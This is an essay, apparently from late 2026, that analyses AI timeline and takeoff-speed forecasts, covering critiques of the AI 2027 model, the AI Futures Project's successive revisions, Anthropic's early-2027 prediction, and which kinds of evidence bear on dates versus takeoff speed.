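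4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

However large n gets, this never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years, wherever it starts. With a working year of 2,000 hours, and before any speed-up from AI research, it gives these waiting times:

| Time horizon at the start | Threshold | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
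| 15 minutes | 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

On the super-exponential curve, the data hardly affect the forecast date. An AI that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman coder about eight months later than one that could do 15-minute tasks.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary but defended the idea that doublings get easier. He argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. This is a reasonable argument that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but a much weaker one that it was already bending in 2025, when time horizons were still measured in minutes. In Lifland's revised model, the bend could start later. He also said that without the bend, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027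 would be significantly less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

The physicist also objected that the models had far too many adjustable parameters for the 11 data points then available. Two curves with three parameters each fitted those points almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With other defensible curves, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

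Another objection was to the formula for how much AI speeds up research. Applied backwards in time, it implied that research was already more than 60% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they hadn't had time to examine this closely, but that the speed-up seemed reasonable to them.

They also dropped one argument for the super-exponential curve, that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them. They accepted that their RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with the path of the time horizon, and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the second model, but they defended using their own judgement for that step instead of the curve they had fitted to the scores. They apologised for sharing a graph that didn't represent a typical run of the model, and paid the physicist a $500 reward.

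The remaining disagreement was about what such models are for. The physicist thinks people shouldn't base decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or a good record against data. Lifland thinks a forecaster has to include important factors even where data are missing, and that publishing the guesses lets others correct them. That worked here, since the critique depended on the published code. But relying on guesses also means the 2025 date came largely from the forecasters' judgement, which readers could easily have missed among the graphs and simulations.

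### The "delay" of January 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. With median inputs, the old models gave a date of 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. The project's own forecasts for full coding automation moved later by about three to five years, mainly because AI speeds up research less in the new model before it can do all the coding. That early speedup was the part of the critique that Lifland and Kokotajlo had examined least. The project also said that changes to the model had affected its views more than new evidence about AI.

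Newspapers reported this as a delay. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the forecasters had predicted that fully autonomous coding would "likely occur by 2027". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that such articles confused three different numbers.

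The mode is the most likely single year, which can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 13% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and less in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is early 2030, and there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

The third number is a model's output when every input is set to its median. This can differ from the median result of many simulations that vary the inputs. In the earlier example, two waits could each last one year or ten. The median of each wait is one year, so a single run with median inputs gives year two, but the median outcome is year eleven.

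When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was the mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, the year he thought most likely. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) records that the scenario's dates were close to his median when the team began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that the team kept 2027 because it was still the mode and because changing it would have been annoying. It suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

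Several newspapers compared this mode with the new model's output at median inputs. They also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs were Lifland's, which the project's website displayed by default. The project accepts some of the blame, since it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, however, Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers reported this delay correctly, but they were wrong to say the forecasters had ever been confident of 2027.

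### Anthropic's early-2027 date

Anthropic had made a bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Critics had little to check because Anthropic described the milestone only loosely and gave no trend, curve or threshold.

Ryan Greenblatt first made the milestone precise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could do virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote work in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. Anthropic's prediction fails if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

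A precise definition matters because AI may meet one part of the description years before another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed proving unsolved theorems among the abilities of powerful AI. AI has since done that, but humans still set the direction of AI research.

Greenblatt then compressed the AI 2027 scenario to fit Anthropic's date, to see what would have to happen first. AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. It would then have to fully automate their work in December and all AI research in February 2027. By contrast, METR's trend implied that at the end of 2026, AI would complete 16-hour tasks only about half the time, and Greenblatt expected AI to do worse on real work inside a company.

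He considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend:

- **AI speeds up its own development.** He thought that AI could make engineers much faster before this greatly changed the pace of AI progress.
- **Time horizons grow super-exponentially.** The curve would have to bend sharply within about two doublings, which he considered unlikely.
- **Researchers make a breakthrough.** Breakthroughs large enough to break the trend seem to come about once a decade rather than every couple of years.

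Later evidence is mixed. Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2x coding uplift is well behind the path Greenblatt described, but the result of Anthropic's own spring survey was ahead of it. METR's November finding that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast weakens Greenblatt's first reply. But it isn't enough to support the prediction, which requires AI to automate the research completely within months.

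### Earlier dates again

The AI Futures Project moved its dates forward three times in 2026. These are its forecasters' medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
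| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave two main reasons for moving its forecast dates earlier. METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the threshold for the Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

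The project also compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. In the scenario, AI automates coding about 1.75 years after the scenario's publication. At 75% of that pace, this would take 2.3 years and happen in mid-2027.

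This average combines very different measures. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario in February, while scores on a well-known programming test were well behind. A critic pointed out that the speed-up of AI research, which matters most to the story, had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the project's own estimate. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, adjusted to the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the faulty graph that the team had published. The same measurements could therefore mean that the forecast was on track or about 50% too fast, depending on the curve used for comparison.

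August's dates were only slightly earlier than April's, but the next revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November to METR's report on Anthropic. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

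Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. They calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

Several simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched the observed 1.7x, which gave a median of February 2027. That median deserves less weight because it comes from a small, extreme set of simulations in a model that had just failed to predict the 1.7x. The team looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

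### Five kinds of attack

Critics of forecast dates usually aim at one of the four choices or at the precision of the result. The effects on the date can be very different:

| Target | Example | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that automates AI research may still lack other skills | It may be right, but for a narrower event |
| Trend | Surveys exaggerate coding uplift | Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x adds a year |
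| Curve | Doublings may not get 10% shorter each time | A steady doubling time adds 1.3 to 3 years in AI 2027's first model |
| Threshold | A 20x uplift may not mean that AI can work alone | Raising it to 100x adds a year |
| Precision | Forecasters chose many inputs by judgement | The median may not move, but the range widens |

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, criticizes both the milestone and the trend in the November forecast. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence that an AI able to do such research would soon match experts in every other field, where useful data may be much harder to collect. It therefore gives people who already doubted that step no reason to change their minds. This objection applies only to the forecast of AI that matches experts at everything, not to the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

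Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

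His third objection is to polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much AI sped up their work. The answers reached 12x in October. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7x speed-up would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was 40% of staff, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. However, they were comparing the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3x leaves out any help the older model already gave.

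Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the new dates a move in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that people use "timelines" for several different events: the arrival of a particular ability, visible effects on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people who quote different years may therefore not disagree.

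False precision is harder to correct than a bad threshold because a better number doesn't fix it. The forecasters publish wide ranges. In December 2025, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between mid-2027 and 2085. In August, Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. But these corrections are also guesses, and the surprise in November suggests that the model's range for AI's effect on research was too narrow on the fast side.

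Uncertainty about a date is therefore not a reason to expect a later one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic; when they said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months.

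## How dates and takeoff speeds depend on each other

In any one version of the future, simple arithmetic links a date to a takeoff:

date of superintelligence = date of an earlier milestone + length of the takeoff from that milestone

If AI takes over AI research in March 2029 and superintelligence follows 18 months later, superintelligence arrives in September 2030. Adding the wait to the starting date works for any single possible future, but not for medians taken across many of them. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP that his median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything were three years apart, but his median estimate of the wait between them was only about 1.25 years.

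Someone can reject an early date and still expect a fast takeoff. In a piece published by Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt criticizes Anthropic's early-2027 prediction because of how much AI would have to achieve in a short time. But he still expects AI to go from parity in AI research to beating top experts at nearly everything in under two years. If he is right on both counts, Anthropic's date is too early, but a fast takeoff could still begin in 2031.

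A forecast of when takeoff will end depends on both when it starts and how long it lasts. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to come first, and it hadn't arrived yet. Less than 14 months remained until 2028, so their forecast implies at least a 35% to 65% chance that the second milestone follows the first in less than 14 months. Anyone who accepts the forecast therefore also accepts that a fast takeoff is at least that likely, perhaps without having considered the arguments for one.

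### Early help from AI moves both

Forecasts of dates and takeoff speeds also share assumptions. Suppose that human researchers alone would need ten years to build AI that fully automates AI research. If AI makes research 2.5 times as fast from the halfway point on, the second half takes two years instead of five, and full automation arrives after seven years. A forecaster who expects this much help from partly capable AI will usually expect even more from fully capable AI, and so a faster takeoff.

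The AI Futures Project's change of model in December 2025 shows how much early help matters to a date. With median inputs, a superhuman coder arrived about five years later in the new model than in the version of the AI 2027 model closest to it. The AI Futures Project divided the delay roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
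| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| The leading company adds chips and staff more slowly | 1 year |
| Software progress needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The first change corrected two problems in the old model. The model didn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so it assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software progress would permanently go twice as fast. It also overestimated the contribution of AI that was only partway to automating coding, partly because of a bug.

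Two of these corrections concern the assumptions behind a fast takeoff that research gains outpace the growing difficulty of ideas and that limited computing power doesn't stop the loop. Someone who changes their mind about either assumption should usually change their forecasts of both the date and the takeoff speed. Slower hiring delays the first milestone, but the number of human researchers hardly matters after AI has replaced them.

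Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur together in the project's simulations. In 17% of all simulations, the feedback from improving research taste was at least as strong as the AI 2027 model assumed. The share was 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Part of this link comes from the forecasters' assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste.

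Lifland expects a link because an early arrival would be evidence about how hard AI is to build. If companies fully automate coding within a year, it must have taken relatively little extra computing power and research, so getting from there to superintelligence will probably take less too. Greenblatt reasons similarly in Redwood Research's report on large software tasks, where he concludes that AI is already more useful than he thought and also expects faster progress over the rest of the year.

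Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real. If the first milestone comes late, the world will have far more chips by then, and the first method that works may use them very inefficiently. AI researchers would then have a huge supply of computing power and a lot of room to use it more efficiently, which could make a late takeoff extremely fast.

### When a slower takeoff means an earlier date

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that the dispute over fast and slow takeoff is mostly about what happens before superintelligence. He expected very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, and to transform the economy in the meantime. A slow takeoff in this sense means AI has large effects sooner.

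If the date of superintelligence stays fixed, the equation implies that a slower takeoff begins earlier. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. With a one-year takeoff, the large effects begin in 2039, but with an eight-year takeoff they begin in 2032. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast may therefore need to prepare for disruption earlier than people who expect a fast takeoff.

In the model from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, partial automation also brings full automation closer. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. If the computing power needed for full automation is fixed, a wider gap between the two milestones means that the 20% milestone comes earlier, so AI has longer to speed up research and attract investment.

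In Davidson's simulations, automation makes the passage between the two milestones about 2.5 times as fast, which is why the ten-year example above used that number. This table varies the point at which AI starts to help:

| Human-only progress before AI starts to help | Takeoff, from first help to full automation | Full automation arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 3 years | Year 5.5 |
| 5 years | 2 years | Year 7 |
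| 7.5 years | 1 year | Year 8.5 |
| 10 years | None | Year 10 |

In this example, shortening takeoff by a year delays full automation by a year and a half. Davidson found the same ratio in his full model, where making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years. The match is closer than one should expect from such a crude example, because help from AI builds up gradually in the full model.

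Davidson thought that AI could probably fail to automate all cognitive work by 2060 only if full automation needed an enormous amount of computing power and AI was also of little use until shortly before that point. Otherwise, useful AI that fell short of full automation would bring in money for further development and speed it up.

This seems to contradict the link in the AI Futures Project's simulations, where early dates go with fast takeoffs. The difference is in what stays fixed. Davidson's trade-off assumes that the difficulty of full automation is known, but forecasters are very uncertain about it. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 100,000, dates moved earlier and takeoff became faster:

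| Calculations needed for full automation with 2020 software (median) | Median date of full automation | Median takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| 10^31 | 2033 | 1.7 years |

If full automation is easier to reach, the gap between the start of takeoff and full automation is likely to be smaller. The largest training runs would also still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so companies could cross much of the gap just by increasing that share.

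Evidence that advanced AI is easier to build than expected supports both an earlier date for full automation and a faster takeoff. Evidence that weak AI is already speeding up research, if full automation looks as hard as before, supports an earlier date but a longer period between weak AI and full automation. Neither kind of evidence shows how long AI takes to get from full automation to superintelligence, because that period begins after the date being forecast.

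### How the AI Futures Project changed its takeoff estimates

The project's takeoff estimates have changed along with its dates, but not always in the same direction. In December 2025, the project forecast later dates and a slower takeoff. The takeoff forecast slowed mainly because the forecasters made a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, based on how fast AI had passed through the human range of ability at other tasks.

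In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at the old ratio and 45 months at the new one. The new model also includes growing computing power and better coding, so its takeoffs are faster than this comparison suggests. The chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median was 38% in the new model.

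Lifland then adjusted the two parts of his forecast in opposite directions. According to the AI Futures Project, in January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was a year and a half earlier. This cut the gap between the two median dates from about five and a half years to two and a half.

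Lifland thought that unknown mistakes in the model would tend to both delay and slow takeoff, but that the model's omission of hardware and the wider economy mattered more. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, a much smaller change than he made to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than three years. In the podcast, he gave a median of two years between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, with a roughly one-in-five chance of ten years or more.

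In April, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, but the time between them changed little. Kokotajlo's median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts stayed roughly a year apart.

In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, but a change to the forecasting model made takeoff slower. The forecasters had previously assumed that better software improves AI immediately. They now simulated the training runs needed to put those improvements into a new AI model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. A three-month training run adds little delay when software efficiency takes a year to double, but a lot when it could double in weeks. The change therefore affects the speed of takeoff much more than the date when it starts.

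Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also adjusted the model's takeoff lengths by hand. He gave a quarter of the simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. He also gave most of the simulated takeoffs a maximum length of two, five or ten years, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. These adjustments are guesses, and they make very short and very long takeoffs less likely.

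Kokotajlo has said that he trusts the model less for takeoff speeds than for dates, because people understand the automation of AI research poorly. The revisions support his caution, because forecasters predicted a slower takeoff after accounting for training runs and a faster one after accounting for hardware, and neither change required new evidence about AI.

### Four combinations and who holds them

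For this comparison, "early" means that AI takes over AI research before 2030. "Fast" means that AI becomes far better than human experts at nearly everything within about three years of taking over AI research.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early date** | The AI Futures Project's forecasters, Mowshowitz and apparently Christiano, all in November 2026 | A view that Tadepalli describes and finds plausible |
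| **Late date** | Davidson in 2023, Lifland in January 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor, with reservations |

More forecasters have recently come to expect a takeoff that is both early and fast. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly lead to broader superintelligence, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with AI possibly taking over within six to twelve months. Christiano's reputation as an advocate of slow takeoff is therefore a poor guide to his current forecast. His 2018 argument was about whether large effects would come before superintelligence, and it did not require those effects to be far away.

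Many people want an **early and slow** takeoff, including OpenAI according to some accounts of its strategy, though this is a preference rather than a forecast. The argument for expecting one is that AI may soon automate AI research but then need years to collect data in other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck "generally plausible" but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

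Some forecasts combine a late date with a fast takeoff. Davidson's 2023 median for full automation was 2043, and he expected superintelligence less than a year later. Lifland's January 2026 dates were earlier than that, but they also put a fairly short takeoff in the 2030s. Lifland has since moved to an early date. Davidson's more recent toy model, which Lifland and colleagues cite, puts superintelligence about a year away if software alone can sustain an acceleration, but this conditional result isn't a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Kokotajlo's argument about accumulated chips remains a good reason to take this combination seriously.

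Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, but their argument is about adoption and doesn't depend on AI research being automated late. Their view fits the "late and slow" part of the table only if takeoff means a change in the world rather than in AI's abilities.

Some people's stated views fit more than one cell. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. AI could meet that date by taking over research in 2027 and reaching superintelligence almost three years later, or by taking over research in mid-2029 and reaching it six months later. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical about self-improving AI. This is a view about takeoff, and it could go with almost any date for the first milestone.

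### What the main criticisms would change

Critics of AI forecasts often appear to be on the same side even when their objections have quite different consequences. This table shows what would follow if each objection were correct:

| Objection | Date when AI takes over AI research | Takeoff after that |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early-2027 prediction requires too much progress too soon | Later | No change |
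| AI 2027's time-horizon curve reached infinity almost regardless of the data | Later or less certain | No change |
| New ideas get harder to find faster than forecasters assume | Later | Slower |
| Extra chips for experiments, not AI, caused much of Anthropic's recent acceleration | Later | Less evidence for a fast one |
| Extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of computing power | Slightly later | Much slower |
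| Other fields need data that is slow to collect | No change | Slower outside AI research |
| Organisations take a long time to adopt AI | Little change | Slower in the economy |

The same critic can appear in several rows. The physicist who criticized AI 2027's curve also objected to its estimates of how much AI was already speeding up research, and that objection applies to takeoff as well. Tadepalli's doubts about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration apply to both the timeline and takeoff forecasts, but his point about other fields doesn't affect the date of automated AI research.

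Shortages of computing power, the subject of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, affect forecasts of takeoff speed much more than forecasts of dates. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally and that the number of chips is fixed. If σ is 0.67 instead of 1, doubling research labour makes progress 1.37 times as fast instead of 1.41 times, which hardly affects a date. A thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 3.8 times as fast instead of 32 times. The increase from AI is probably closer to twofold before full automation and closer to a thousandfold afterwards.

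Arguments about AI adoption usually concern only its effect on the economy, but very slow adoption could also delay distant milestones by leaving AI companies with less money for chips.

### "The date slipped, so there will be no takeoff"

A missed date is usually only weak evidence against a fast takeoff. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated what would happen if events kept following the AI 2027 scenario at 65% of its pace. In the scenario, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At the slower pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting about a year late and taking about 18 months instead of 12. That would still be a very fast takeoff. Before accounting for help from AI, they expected progress to be slower than the 65% pace, because companies can't keep adding chips and staff at the same rate.

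The project's simulations give a rough idea of how much a missed date should change someone's mind. Suppose a superhuman coder had a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. Its arrival that year would have raised the chance of strong feedback from research taste from 17% to 35%. If it didn't arrive that year, the chance would fall only to about 15%, because in most of the simulated futures with strong feedback, the superhuman coder arrived later.

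When AI progress is delayed, the reason for the delay matters more to a takeoff forecast than its length. If AI turns out to help researchers much less than expected, forecasts of both the date and the takeoff speed should change. If a shortage of electricity delays new data centres, the date moves back, but the number of improvements left to discover stays the same. If AI is less useful than expected before full automation, but full automation is no harder to reach, Davidson's model gives a later date and faster progress in the final stage.

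Lifland expects the growth of computing power and research staff to slow considerably in the 2030s if AI hasn't automated much work by then, so a delay of a few years could become much longer if it outlasts the period of rapid investment. This is a good reason for the long tails in his date forecasts, but it has little bearing on what would happen once AI did take over the research.

### "Progress is fast, so takeoff is near"

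Fast progress brings the first milestone nearer, even if it never accelerates. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the super-exponential curve in his forecast with a steady exponential, which delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster growth of recent time horizons, which had been doubling about every four months, the predicted date became 2030.

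Kokotajlo also doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was the beginning of an explosion. Progress on other tests had sped up too, including tests that nobody expected to show super-exponential growth. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning. They couldn't keep increasing it at that rate once reinforcement learning took up most of their training computation, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. A burst of progress caused by this spending would bring the Automated Coder nearer but provide little evidence about what happens afterwards.

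The November forecast has a better basis, because METR estimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. But part of the forecast doesn't depend on further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extended recent improvements in research taste in a straight line and found that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027, because progress is already faster than it used to be and the milestone is not far off. As the milestone gets closer, its date depends less on acceleration, because acceleration has less time to build up. For example, if one year of work remains, doubling the pace saves only six months.

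A takeoff depends on how fast AI's contribution to progress is growing, as well as on its current size. Lifland and colleagues' median of February 2027 came from simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times six months earlier, in May, the forecast moved later. That growth is rapid, but it was slower than in most of the simulations that had reached 1.7 by November.

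## Which evidence bears on takeoff speed and which on dates

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will take over AI research early, meaning before 2030. She puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 60% if it does and 50% if it takes longer. Her overall chance of a fast takeoff is then

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 50% = 54%

If humans still do much of the research in 2030, she has to give up the early date, but the probability she gives to a fast takeoff falls only from 54% to 50%.

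Most evidence is weaker than that. Suppose she sees something twice as likely in a world with an early date, such as AI solving a hard benchmark ahead of schedule. Her chance of an early date rises from 40% to 57%, but her chance of a fast takeoff rises only from 54% to just under 56%. If she instead sees something twice as likely in a world with a fast takeoff, her chance of a fast takeoff rises from 54% to 70%, and her chance of an early date rises only from 40% to 42%.

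Two forecasters might both see a 40% chance of an early date and a 54% chance of a fast takeoff, but disagree about how strongly the two are linked. The first sees only a weak link, so evidence about one has little effect on her forecast of the other. The second puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 90% if the date is early and 30% if it is late, so ruling out the early date lowers his figure from 54% to 30%. The 54% alone doesn't show how differently the two should react to the same missed date.

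### What different observations show

| Observation | Date when AI takes over AI research | Takeoff after that |
|---|---|---|
| AI misses a milestone | Later | Little change, unless AI is helping researchers less than expected |
| AI solves a benchmark early | Earlier, if the benchmark resembles AI research | Little change |
| The time horizon doubles more quickly | Earlier | Little change until the cause is clear |
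| Software efficiency improves faster at fixed computing power | Earlier | Faster, if research effort hasn't grown to match |
| Generation times get shorter | Slightly earlier | Faster |
| Experiments produce more progress per unit of computing power | Slightly earlier | Faster, because chips hold AI researchers back less |
| Each new model raises research productivity by more than the last one did | Earlier | Faster |

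Milestones, benchmarks and time horizons measure how far AI has come. The other observations are about the process that improves AI, so they are better evidence of what would happen if AI ran that process.

Efficiency gains are good evidence about takeoff only if researchers measure them at fixed computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what can go wrong otherwise. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training, and suppose that

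capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms then help only while there is enough computing power to use them. If computing power (T) rises from 10 to 100 and the algorithms stay ahead of it, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. The usual method divides capability by computing power and attributes a tenfold improvement to the algorithms. But if T had stayed at 10, capability would have stayed at 100, however good the algorithms became. Real algorithms probably aren't this dependent on scale, but a company could check by training models of several sizes with both last year's methods and this year's.

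The productivity of experiments is also easiest to interpret alongside the amount of AI labour. If a company uses ten times as much AI labour each year and keeps getting more progress from the same experiment chips, the chips aren't yet limiting progress. If progress per chip levels off while AI labour keeps growing, the chips have probably become the limit.

Generation times are harder to observe from outside. The gap between a company's releases is a poor guide, because a company can develop several models at once.

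### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026, Todd found that most forecasters had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. Some of the errors were large. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

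The biggest surprise was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

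Another group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a different survey. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right for METR's research engineering tasks, but it was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

These results are a good reason to expect earlier dates, especially for AI that does work resembling the benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, because a forecaster could have avoided most of the errors without expecting AI to speed up AI research. Todd's main explanation for the slow forecasts is that AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so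 extending it at a steady rate would have produced better forecasts.

People who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate its acceleration. In METR's 2025 study, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experts gave 20%. Superforecasters also underestimated recent progress the most, so it makes sense to give their 8% less weight. But being wrong about test scores doesn't show that they are wrong about feedback loops, and the 2029 forecasts can't be checked yet.

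Todd's comparison also offers some evidence that the economy is changing slowly. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated AI's capabilities. Revenue is an exception, as Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the AI 2027 scenario, even though overall progress has been slower than in that scenario.

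### Why an accelerating trend is ambiguous

How strongly an accelerating trend points to a takeoff depends on what is causing the acceleration. Progress can accelerate because companies spend more on research, use more chips or have AI do more of the work. Only AI's contribution is part of the loop that could keep accelerating progress without more chips or people.

AI progress sped up in 2024, probably with little help from AI itself, which was not yet doing much of the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

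Anthropic's progress in early 2026 is harder to explain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the company's Mythos Preview model, discusses Anthropic's internal version of the same index. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the starting model because the second calculation relies on a single jump in two months.

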